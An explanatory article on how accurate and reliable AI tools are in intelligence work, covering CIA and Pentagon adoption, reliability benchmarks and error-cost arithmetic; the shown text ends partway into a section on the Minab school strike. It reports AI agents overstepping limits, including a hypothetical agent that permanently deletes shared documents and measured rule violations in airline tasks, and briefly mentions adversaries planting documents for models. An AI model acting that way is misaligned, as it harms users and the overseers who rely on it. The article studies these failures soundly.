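# Accuracy and reliability of AI tools in intelligence analysis and other high-stakes work

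## What do analysts use software for, and how can it be wrong?

Intelligence analysts turn information about foreign governments, armed groups and other subjects into judgements that officials can act on. Agencies collect far more than people can read, so analysts have depended on software for decades. Most of that software belongs to what engineers would call a legacy pipeline, the older chain of databases, keyword filters, fixed rules and manual entry that prepares raw data for analysts. In the last few years, agencies have begun adding language models to that chain or replacing parts of it with them. Language models are AI systems, trained on text, that answer questions, summarise, translate and draft.

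Whether such a change is an improvement depends on accuracy and reliability. Accuracy is the share of a tool's outputs that are correct across a set of cases. Reliability describes how the tool behaves from one case to the next, such as whether it gives the same result twice and whether its failures stay small. A tool can become more accurate but less reliable. This matters in intelligence work because a wrong output can lead to a raid on the wrong house or a failure to give a warning.

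Martin's *AI and expertise*, an article for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes intelligence work as delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so case officers recruit someone who can, and satellites photograph enemy missiles that military planners cannot inspect. Decision-makers delegate first the observation and then the interpretation of what is observed. Someone who has delegated the observation is badly placed to check the result.

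### From an intercept to a decision

In an invented example, a collection system picks up a phone message in Arabic: "Tell Yusuf the parts reach the port on Thursday." The message will usually pass through all of the steps that follow, though their order varies by agency.

Foreign-language text has to be translated. In older systems, it waits for a linguist or goes through a program that translates phrase by phrase and often produces clumsy English. Readers who see a garbled sentence know to check the original. A language model produces smooth English within seconds, but its wrong translations read about as smoothly as its correct ones.

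Analysts next use software to extract names and places. Older software compares each word with a list, so it recognizes variants of "Yusuf" such as Yousef, Youssef or Iousef only if somebody has entered them. A language model can identify a name from its position in the sentence, whatever the spelling, but it can also link the message to the wrong person named Yusuf.

The filter then determines whether a person sees the message. Suppose the rule passes on anything that contains "missile" or "warhead", or that comes from a telephone number on a watch list. "The parts" matches nothing, so the message goes into storage unread. A language model told to find messages about weapons shipments might well select it because the wording resembles that of other such messages, but it might also select a conversation between two car mechanics for the same reason.

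Material that survives goes into a database, where a clerk or a program fills in the date, sender, place and subject. The old pipeline is prone to typing errors and outdated records, which can have grave results. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, the CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that none of the databases used to check targets had the embassy's correct location. A language model can fill in the same fields and add a summary, but the summary may include details that weren't in the source. "Missile parts will arrive at the port on Thursday" reads like a faithful account of an intercept, but the word "missile" was never in the intercept. The next reader will probably see the database record without hearing the original recording.

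A satellite image goes through similar steps. A human interpreter counts the vehicles in a compound, or a simple program marks whatever has changed since last week's picture. An image-recognition system may then label a long vehicle as a missile launcher, and a language model may turn that label into a sentence. Each conversion loses some of the doubt that a person looking at the blurred shape would have had.

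Finally, an analyst compares the record with others and writes a report, following the agency's tradecraft standards (its rules for sourcing and argument). Reviewers read the draft, and a decision-maker reads the finished report or perhaps only its first lines. Each hand-over gives someone a chance to notice a mistake. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes to replace this sequence with a real-time exchange in which collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time. That would be faster, but it would leave fewer natural pauses for checking the work unless the designers put them back.

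The legacy filter consistently misses whatever its rules do not name, and anyone with access to the rules can work out what it will drop. The language model's characteristic error is the hallucination, a fluent statement that its sources or the facts do not support. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), also in *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that such systems generate many "convincing-but-wrong hypotheses" and that analysts may give them too much weight because they sound authoritative.

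This contrast is only a tendency, since keyword filters also raise many false alarms ("missile" turns up in film reviews) and language models also leave things out. A statement that goes beyond the documents may also be a valuable inference rather than a hallucination. At a conference covered in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom gave the hypothetical example of a system that could use maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans to infer which military units will soon struggle to be ready, although no single document contains that assessment. Lee was concerned about secrecy, but his example also shows why checking is laborious, since a valuable inference and an invention can both be missing from every source on file.

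### Counting the errors

Suppose a tool sorts 1,000 documents, of which 20 really concern an arms shipment, and flags 50 of them for an analyst. (The numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.)

| | About a shipment | Not about a shipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 34 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 946 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The 34 documents that the tool flagged wrongly are false positives. The 4 shipments it missed are false negatives. The base rate is the share of all cases that contain what is being searched for, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%.

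Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 16 of 50, or 32%. Recall is the share of real cases that the tool flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. An analyst who opens the flagged documents soon notices the low precision, because about two in three are a waste of time. Low recall is harder to notice, because the four missed documents are mixed in with 946 harmless ones and nobody has a reason to open any of them.

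Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, including decisions not to flag a document. Here it is (16 + 946) / 1,000, or 96.2%. A tool that flagged nothing would have a higher accuracy, 98%, because it would be right about all 980 irrelevant documents, but its recall would be zero. When the base rate is low, accuracy mostly measures how well a tool handles irrelevant documents.

Most tools also have a setting that controls how readily they flag documents. Suppose the agency loosens it and the tool flags 150 documents, including 19 of the 20 real ones. Recall rises to 95%, precision drops to just under 13% and accuracy falls to 86.8%. An agency that fears a missed attack above all may still prefer this setting despite its lower accuracy. The agency can't make that choice from the table alone, because the table doesn't show how much harm each kind of error does.

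These terms were made for yes-or-no decisions and are harder to apply to a language model's prose. If each statement in a summary is treated as a case and the source supports nine out of ten, precision is 90%. To measure recall, somebody must first list what the summary should contain, and people will disagree about the list. The bottom right-hand cell has no sensible equivalent, because there is no limit to the number of false statements a model could have made but didn't. A claim that a summarising tool is "95% accurate" therefore means little until its maker explains what was counted.

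### What agencies use now

In 2024, some managers in American and Australian intelligence agencies still banned generative AI or severely limited its use, according to *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a report by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, and an Australian partner. The managers doubted the technology, lacked clear legal guidance and questioned what it could add to the work of expert analysts. SCSP considered the technical worries well founded at the time.

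Two years later, on 9 April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis described the agency's plans at a public event of the same think tank. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, Ellis said that the agency had more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, drawing on Politico, adds that the projects covered areas such as data processing and translation, which are early steps in the pipeline.

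Accounts of that first report differ on whether people were involved. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written with no human involvement, and The Decoder calls it fully autonomous. Defense One says only that AI generated it, so a person could still have chosen the material or corrected the draft. Neither Defense One nor Semafor mentions the report's subject, its readers or whether anyone later found it to be right. The report is evidence that the CIA was willing to produce one this way, but it can't yet be used to judge accuracy.

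The "AI coworkers" in Ellis's speech are assistants inside the software that analysts already use. Semafor reports that they will be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. They are meant to sort incoming material, flag trends, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Ellis said that they would not do analysts' thinking for them, and Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* notes that humans would stay in the process. But they are also meant to help draft key judgements, the conclusions at the top of a report, which may be all that a busy official reads. Helping to draft a judgement is hard to separate from helping to make it. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, within a decade.

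The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* describes OSIRIS, a language-model tool that the CIA already uses to summarise large volumes of publicly available data. Analysts can also put questions to its chatbot.

American intelligence agencies are under pressure to use more of this software. The CIA reorganised its technology and acquisition offices in mid-2026, according to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026). *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, as saying that no approach to new technology is free of risk. Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, goes further in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, warning that the American intelligence agencies could become obsolete if they do not change. Ratcliffe is surely right, and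 the legacy pipeline carries risks too, but his point does not help anyone decide whether those risks are larger than the risks of new technology.

The Pentagon has moved faster and on a much larger scale. GenAI.mil, its general-purpose AI platform, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini models. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the addition of OpenAI's and xAI's chatbots on 1 September 2026. The platform is mainly for office work. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* lists planning, policy, logistics and administration among the intended uses of the ChatGPT version. That version is accredited for sensitive but unclassified information. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, wants to extend the platform to higher classification levels, according to *Cameron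 Stanley* (Edwards, 2026).

Officials mostly report GenAI.mil's success in numbers of users, but those numbers do not all measure the same thing. In June, DefenseScoop (2026) quoted Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that 1.5 million people were using AI every day, up from 80,000 users in December. Later that month, Stanley's office, the CDAO, said 1.6 million people had used GenAI.mil at least once in its first six months, so Michael's daily figure seems too high. In September, Graham (2026) reported the highest figure so far, more than 2 million users in one week.

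In one small example of older software being replaced, the CDAO is moving the Pentagon's collection of more than 50,000 policy documents, which has had a search engine called GAMECHANGER, into GenAI.mil, starting with a Gemini product. Users of a search engine must read the documents it returns, whereas a chatbot gives them an answer they can use without reading the documents.

BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some early users praised the platform for writing memos and slides, while some officials questioned its results because of hallucinations and bias. To address this, the Pentagon had the model draw on retrieved search results, but some service members objected that cached Google results could also corrupt the answers.

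By November 2026 a Pentagon task force was working alongside military units to build tools on GenAI.mil and on Maven, another military AI system. MeriTalk reports that one agent cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, and that another cut the time for a process in writing reports of events on the ground from 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These are real gains if the output is as good as before, but intelligence agencies publish no error rates for tools of this kind.

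### Why intelligence is a hard case

Secrecy is part of the reason, but an agency that wanted to publish an error rate would often struggle to calculate one. To fill in the table of 1,000 documents, somebody must know the truth about each one, including the 950 that the tool set aside. In much intelligence work, nobody ever finds out. If analysts warn of an attack and none comes, the warning may have been false, or the plotters may have noticed the extra guards and given up.

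The people being watched also have reason to make the tool fail, a problem that software for detecting tumours does not have. An arms dealer who suspects a keyword filter will stop using the keyword, and one who suspects a language model can plant documents for it to summarise. A test on last year's intercepts therefore measures how well the tool handled last year's habits, and its accuracy may start to fall on the day it goes into service.

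The case of an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball combined all of these difficulties long before language models existed. He told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. American analysts relied on his account, and Colin Powell, then secretary of state, presented it to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003. That same month, United Nations inspectors visited the site he had described and found no sign of the laboratories. The United States and its allies still invaded in March. The Iraq Survey Group, which they sent to search the country afterwards, found no such laboratories either, but by then it was too late to reverse the decision to go to war.

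## How can a tool be more accurate and yet less reliable?

An agency that never learns whether a judgement was true can still check whether its software gives the same answer when asked the same question twice. That consistency can matter more to its analysts than a few extra points of accuracy.

One hypothetical tool, A, always succeeds on the same 80% of its tasks and always fails on the other 20%. Another, B, has a 90% chance of success on every task, and which attempts fail is purely random. B is ten percentage points more accurate.

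Suppose both tools copy names and dates from captured documents into a database, and A fails only on handwritten pages. An office that knows this can give the handwritten pages to a clerk and the typed ones to A, which then makes no mistakes. B is equally accurate on both kinds of page, so it gets about 100 in every 1,000 wrong whichever kind it is given. Nothing about a page shows whether B got it wrong, so somebody has to check all 1,000 to find the errors. A list of the pages B got wrong yesterday doesn't help, because today it may get those right and others wrong.

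A's advantage depends on the office knowing where A fails. If A failed on an arbitrary fifth of pages that looked like all the rest, its errors would be as hard to find as B's, and there would be twice as many. B's randomness can also be useful. If each attempt is independent, running B three times and taking the majority answer raises its accuracy from 90% to 97.2%, whereas running A three times changes nothing.

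### The four dimensions

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University compared how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other industries judge safety-critical equipment in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Four concerns recurred: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The group turned these into twelve measures for AI agents, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

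A system is consistent if it behaves the same way each time under the same conditions. To measure consistency, a tester runs each task several times and records the share of successful runs, *p*.

*Outcome consistency = the average, over all tasks, of (2p − 1)²*

A task scores 1 if the tool always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the tool succeeds half the time. The score is based on the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This variance is at most 0.25, and dividing it by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². Tool A therefore scores 1, and Tool B scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. The score measures consistency, not success, so a tool that failed every task would also score 1. Scores based on only a few runs are also somewhat too high on average. With five runs per task, Tool B would average about 0.71, because it would get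 many tasks right five times in a row by luck.

The Princeton group also measured whether an agent takes similar steps in a similar order and uses similar amounts of time and money. The steps matter to a reviewer who has to reconstruct how an agent reached its answer.

Robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions change. The score is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1. A tool that gets 80% of tasks right as originally worded and 60% after somebody rephrases them scores 0.75.

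Predictability is whether a tool's reported confidence indicates when it is likely to fail. The first of three measures is calibration, which is how closely the reported confidence matches how often the tool is right at that level of confidence.

*Calibration = 1 − the average gap between reported confidence and the share of right answers*

The tester groups the answers by reported confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The score is one minus that average. If a tool reports 90% confidence in 100 answers and 70 of them are right, the gap is 0.20 and the score is 0.80.

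Discrimination is whether right answers carry higher confidence than wrong ones.

*Discrimination = pairs in which the right answer had the higher confidence ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong answer*

A score of 1 means that every right answer ranked above every wrong one. Confidence figures picked at random would score about 0.5.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. In the formula, *c* is the reported confidence, from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

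*Brier score = 1 − the average of (c − y)²*

Statisticians usually report the average itself, so that lower is better, but the Princeton group subtracts it from 1 to match its other measures.

If Tool B reports 90% confidence every time, its calibration is perfect, but the figure doesn't help users find errors because it is the same for right and wrong answers. Its Brier score is 0.91, the best average score possible for forecasts made before the attempt, because every task really does have a 90% chance of success. Tool A can score 1 on all three measures if it reports 100% for typed pages and 0% for handwritten ones. If it reports 100% for everything, its calibration and Brier scores both drop to 0.80. A tool may therefore give no warning of its failures even when they are consistent enough to predict.

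Rabanser and colleagues define safety narrowly, by how much damage an agent's failures do. They imagine two agents that manage files, both with an accuracy of 80%. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, and the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. Similarly, in intelligence work, misspelling a street name does less damage than linking a message to the wrong man named Yusuf. To calculate the safety score, the tester multiplies the share of tasks in which the agent broke a rule by the average severity of those violations (0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high) and subtracts the product from 1.

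The overall reliability score is the simple average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. They treat any decline in safety as a separate bar to using the agent. But their safety score has some of the same weakness, because an agent that does the most serious kind of harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits minor violations in 4%.

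### Results from 15 models

The Princeton group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over the 24 months up to mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by searching the web, reading files and running code. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the group used 26 airline tasks from it, such as changing a booking.

Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. In further tests, the group paraphrased the instructions, changed the format of dates and data, and caused about one in five of the agents' calls to outside software to fail. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model, GPT-4o, read the records and judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

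Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most agents handled software failures well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. In an intelligence agency, two analysts could ask about the same arms shipment in different words and get different answers. A reviewer who saw only one answer would have no reason to suspect the discrepancy.

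Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, meaning that they estimated more accurately how often they would fail overall. Their discrimination, or ability to pick out the failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

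The project's online results give exact scores for individual models. The figures below come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Model and release date | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.761 | 0.329 | 0.411 | 0.380 | 0.70 |
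| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 0.728 | 0.567 | 0.695 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 0.890 | 0.720 | 0.844 | 0.89 |

Claude 3 Haiku failed about four times in five, but its consistency looks respectable because it mostly failed at the same tasks. GPT-5.5 was almost four times as accurate and only slightly more consistent. GPT-5.5's accuracy is close to Tool A's. If it had been equally likely to succeed at every task, as Tool B is, its consistency would have been about 0.35. Its actual consistency was 0.829, so it resembles Tool A much more than Tool B. Its discrimination was also clearly better than that of GPT-5.2, whose confidence ratings were little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

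The study's overall verdict of "small improvements" therefore seems a little harsh for τ-bench, but it fits GAIA better. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* lists one agent with an accuracy of 20.0% and an outcome consistency of 0.72, and another that was more accurate, at 74.7%, but less consistent, at 0.64. Their overall reliability scores were 0.76 and 0.80, respectively.

Twenty-six airline tasks are a small sample, and the group ran each benchmark with only one set of supporting software. Where it could, it also turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than the ones tested. The group corrected a mistake in its consistency calculation after the first preprint, so earlier figures may be inaccurate, including the range of 30% to 75% that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave in *New Paper* when they announced that preprint.

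### Half the time or four times in five

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how quickly a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, expresses this as a time horizon. The 50% horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the equivalent length for an 80% success rate.

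METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, meaning that it completes tasks of that length about half the time. Its 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes. An office that wants the model to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50% must therefore limit it to tasks about a tenth as long.

METR fits a single S-shaped curve to the model's results on about 230 tasks and reads both horizons from it.

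*80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)*

Here β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and it works out to about 0.6 for Opus 4.6. If β were twice as large, the gap between the horizons would be about threefold instead of tenfold.

The tenfold gap is probably too large. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the whole curve, pushing the 50% horizon up and the 80% horizon down. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon dropped to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to more than 2 hours. METR also tentatively corrected for errors in its estimates of how long people need for each task, which gave horizons of 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, a sixfold gap. Leaving out the publicly available tasks as well narrowed the gap to about fivefold. All these estimates are very uncertain, often by a factor of two in either direction.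 In an earlier note, one of the researchers behind the method at METR (2026) called the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought".

Even a five- or sixfold difference is large, and some work needs a success rate far above 80%. The same researcher thinks certain tasks are worth automating only at 98% or higher. METR can't currently calculate a 99% horizon. It would need roughly 300 very different tasks for each range of task lengths, with far fewer than one in a hundred of them faulty.

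These horizons measure success rates, so they don't show whether a model fails like Tool A or like Tool B. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has some evidence on this for an older model, GPT-5. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and gave mixed results on the rest. By the Princeton formula, that is a consistency of at least two-thirds. A user who knew which tasks were in each group could plan around many of GPT-5's failures, but success on the mixed group would still depend partly on chance.

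### Does reliability follow from accuracy?

A tool that was always right would also be perfectly consistent, and it could correctly report 100% confidence every time. But a tool that still makes mistakes can become more accurate and yet less reliable, so developers cannot count on higher accuracy alone to make it reliable.

This is largely correct for consistency. A tool with accuracy *a* has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², and it reaches that minimum only when every task has the same chance of success. Tool B is therefore as inconsistent as a tool with 90% accuracy can be. The minimum rises to 0.96 at 99% accuracy and 0.996 at 99.9%.

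High accuracy does not guarantee good calibration. A tool that was right 99% of the time but reported 70% confidence in every answer would score only 0.71 on calibration, and its users would waste time checking good answers. High accuracy does limit overconfidence on average, so the same tool would score 0.99 if it always reported 100% confidence. But it would then be as confident in its one wrong answer in a hundred as in the other 99. Only a measure of discrimination would reveal this problem, and the Princeton group found the least dependable progress in discrimination.

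Severity is even less tied to accuracy, because a model can make fewer errors without the remaining ones being less serious. Between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, the share of airline tasks with a rule violation fell from about 64% to 6%, but the average severity of the remaining violations fell only from 0.70 to 0.60. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 19 percentage points, while the share of tasks with a violation rose slightly, from 5.1% to 6.4%. With so few tasks, that increase may well be chance, but there is no sign that the more accurate model was safer.

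Rabanser and colleagues accept that at some level of accuracy the other dimensions would stop mattering. For agents that work without supervision in high-stakes settings, they put that level between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. They say it is their judgement that going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also note that a straight-line projection of their early results would have agents perfectly reliable within three years, but they don't believe it.

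Their threshold seems reasonable for an agent that makes a few hundred decisions a year. An intelligence agency might run a tool on a million messages, and at 99.9% accuracy the tool would get 1,000 of them wrong. Whether that is tolerable depends on whether analysts can identify those 1,000 messages and on what happens to the people named in them.

### What the benchmarks leave out

GAIA is closer to an analyst's research than airline bookings are, so its flat results are probably more relevant to intelligence work. But according to Princeton's *Benchmark*, every GAIA question has a unique answer that a program can verify. An analyst asked whether a general is planning a coup has no such answer to check against, and may have to write "probably" and defend the word. The Princeton group also asked for one confidence rating per task, whereas a report may contain twenty statements that each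 need a different rating.

A faulty answer key can also make a good tool look bad. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so the Princeton group used only the other 26. Without the faulty tasks, the agents' calibration improved markedly, because the benchmark no longer marked confident, correct answers as wrong. An agency that tests a tool against its own past assessments runs the same risk. In early 2003, for example, such a test would have penalized a tool that gave a low probability to Curveball's claims about mobile laboratories.

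The study deliberately leaves out hostile attempts to mislead the agent, such as documents an arms dealer might plant. Its tasks are also short, while an analyst may follow the same subject with the same assistant for months. Rabanser and colleagues expect small errors to build up over long sessions, but their experiments don't measure this.

High consistency may not be desirable in every part of the job. An analyst who asks for alternative explanations of a troop movement wants different ideas, and a tool that produced the same three every time would score well on consistency but be of little use. Rabanser and colleagues suggest choosing and weighting the measures to suit the work. Consistency should count heavily for filling in a database and much less for generating hypotheses.

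A more basic difficulty in borrowing from aviation is the definition of reliability, which engineers normally take to be the probability that a system will work without failure for a given period under given conditions. As Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can yet list all the requests, documents and software that a general-purpose agent will meet, or agree on everything that counts as a failure. They scored behaviour on two sets of tasks and don't claim to have calculated the chance of failure in other work.

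### When the model changes

What an agency learns about a tool's errors applies to the version it tested. Developers replace their models often; OpenAI released GPT-5.5 little more than four months after GPT-5.2. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an update can change reliability in ways that accuracy doesn't capture. Even a small change to an agency's standing instructions to the model can alter its behaviour.

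Suppose the office with Tool A receives 1,000 pages, 800 typed and 200 handwritten. Before the update, the tool gets every typed page right and every handwritten page wrong, so the clerk does the handwritten ones and no errors reach the database. The updated tool gets 150 of the handwritten pages right but only 760 of the typed ones. Its accuracy has risen from 80% to 91%, but the office still sends handwritten pages to the clerk and doesn't check the typed ones, so 40 errors now reach the database.

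## When does an error-prone but more accurate tool improve on the system it replaces?

An agency choosing a new tool usually has an old one that also makes mistakes. Critics and vendors of the new tool both need to compare the harm that follows from each tool's errors. Showing that a language model invents details, or that it is more accurate than a keyword filter, isn't enough to establish which of the two does less harm. The old tool's errors often do more harm than its users believe.

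*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, by David Blair and M. E. Maron (1985), describes a test in which legal staff ran keyword searches on about 40,000 documents from a real lawsuit. The lawyers wanted at least 75% of the relevant documents and thought they were getting them, but actual recall was about 20%. Precision was 79%, so most of what they opened was useful, and nothing they read suggested how much they were missing. An intelligence agency that has used the same filter for twenty years may similarly overestimate how much it catches.

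### Adding up the losses

A simple way to compare two tools is to add up what their errors and the checking cost.

*Expected loss = cost of missed items + cost of false positives that pass review + cost of review*

The expected loss is the average loss over many batches of documents. The numbers in this example are invented. An agency receives 10,000 documents, of which 100 matter. The old keyword filter and the new language model each flag 300. Reviewing a flagged document adds 1 unit of loss, perhaps ten minutes of an analyst's time. A missed document adds 20 units, and a false positive that somebody acts on adds 100.

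Reviewers catch 99% of the old filter's false positives because they are easy to spot, such as a film review that contains the word "missile". The new tool's false positives look much more like true positives, so reviewers catch only 90% of them.

| | Old filter | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents flagged | 300 | 300 |
| Important documents found | 40 | 85 |
| Important documents missed | 60 | 15 |
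| False positives | 260 | 215 |
| Accuracy | 96.8% | 97.7% |
| False positives that pass review | 2.6 | 21.5 |
| Cost of misses | 1,200 | 300 |
| Cost of false positives that pass | 260 | 2,150 |
| Cost of review | 300 | 300 |
| **Expected loss** | **1,760** | **2,750** |

The new tool has better accuracy, precision and recall and produces fewer false positives, but it is the worse choice because about eight times as many false positives get past the reviewers. In this example, an agency with no tool would miss all 100 documents and lose 2,000 units, which is slightly more than it would lose with the old filter and less than it would lose with the new tool.

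Small changes in the assumptions reverse the result. If reviewers caught about 94.6% of the new tool's false positives instead of 90%, the two tools would be equally good, and above that rate the new tool would be better. At 90%, the new tool is better if a false positive is weighted at less than about 48 units, or if a miss is weighted at more than 42.

The last two thresholds are the same. Review takes the same resources with either tool, so the comparison depends only on the new tool's 45 fewer misses and 18.9 more false positives that pass review. The new tool is better whenever acting on a false positive does less than about 2.4 times as much harm as missing a real document. In the example, it does five times as much harm, so the new tool is worse.

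The agency needs to decide whether one raid on the wrong house is worse than two or three missed shipments, which it can do without assigning an absolute value to either. The comparison is unpleasant, but officials already make it implicitly whenever they set a threshold. The answer depends on the task. If the flagged documents only go into an analyst's reading list, a false positive wastes a few minutes and the new tool is clearly better. The same tool, with the same accuracy, may be clearly worse if the documents go to a team that plans raids.

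Better review can also make the new tool better than the old filter. If reviewers took more time and caught 99% of the new tool's false positives, its loss would fall to 815. The agency could then spend up to about four times as much on each review and still do better than with the old filter.

### Where the model is too simple

The formula assumes that reviewers never discard a real document. In practice, stricter reviewers also reject more real documents. Suppose the new tool's reviewers raise their catch rate to 95%, which by the formula should make the tool the better choice, but also discard 5 of the 85 real documents. The loss is then 1,775, slightly more than the old filter's.

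One error that does 10,000 units of harm also counts the same in an average as a hundred errors that do 100 units each. An agency that could survive the hundred small errors but not the large one should set a separate limit on the worst outcome. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their reliability average.

Catch rates are the hardest numbers to obtain. A vendor can't supply them because they depend on the agency's own reviewers, their workload and what they have come to expect from the software. An agency that tests only the tool therefore won't know its catch rates, which determined the result in this example.

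Counting the misses takes a lot of work too. People usually do this by reading a random sample of the documents that a tool set aside. In the example, the old filter set aside 9,700 documents, 60 of which mattered, so a sample of 500 would contain about three that mattered. A sample of 500 from the new tool's discards would contain fewer than one on average, and nearly half of such samples would contain none. The agency would have to read several thousand discarded documents to estimate the difference in misses between the two tools with much confidence.

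### New tools tested against old methods

Medicine has better data than intelligence analysis for comparing a tool with the system it replaces. Researchers who write systematic reviews, which collect every study on a medical question, sort thousands of abstracts by written rules and then copy numbers from the studies that qualify. Traditionally, two people do this independently and then settle any disagreements.

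Cao and colleagues (2025) compared a system they had built from language models with pairs of human reviewers in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. The system found 96.7% of the eligible studies, compared with 81.7% for the human pairs. It correctly rejected 97.9% of the ineligible studies, compared with 98.1% for the humans. When copying data from the studies, the system was 93.1% accurate and the humans were 79.7% accurate.

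If each method kept the same accuracy on the invented batch of 10,000 documents, the language models would find about 97 of the 100 important ones and wrongly flag 208 others, while the human pairs would find 82 and wrongly flag 188. Precision would be similar, at about 32% for the language models and 30% for the human pairs. The main difference is that the language models would miss about 3 important documents and the human pairs would miss 18. When Cao and colleagues repeated 12 published reviews, their system found a median of two eligible studies per review that the original authors had probably overlooked.

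At the costs used above, though, the new tool can make fewer deceptive errors and still match this better baseline. If a later reviewer caught 99% of the humans' false positives, they would have to catch about 98% of the language models' false positives for the two methods to do equally well. When the baseline was the poor keyword filter, the reviewer had to catch only 94.6%.

The developers tested their own system, so an independent test might well find a smaller advantage. The test also used medical abstracts, which are tidy and not meant to deceive the reader. Still, the result is evidence against treating careful manual work as a safe standard that software can't exceed.

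General-purpose models look weaker in event coding, in which researchers turn news reports into records of who attacked whom. In *ConfliBERT*, Brandt and colleagues (2024) compared a small model trained on texts about political conflict with three general-purpose models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. The specialised model had better accuracy, precision and recall, and it was hundreds of times faster. Its design, which dates from 2018, labels text instead of generating it, so the model can mislabel an attack but can't write a plausible but false sentence about one. The three larger models were modest even for 2024, and current ones would probably do better. But an agency that considers only its keyword list and the newest chatbot may overlook a cheaper tool whose errors are easier to catch.

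All of these scores measure output before a reviewer has seen it. They help estimate the first term of the formula but provide little information about the second.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in the country's south. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the school was on the American target list, which makes it a false positive that passed every review.

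Nearly everything known about the cause comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has not released its inquiry. Their accounts agree on most points, but some of them belonged to organisations that may share the blame.

The school building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Straight Arrow News describes satellite images that show a single compound in 2013 and a fence and separate school entrance in 2016. The Los Angeles Times reports that by 2018 there were brightly painted walls next to a football pitch. Ynet's *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike* reports that online maps labelled the school, which had its own website.

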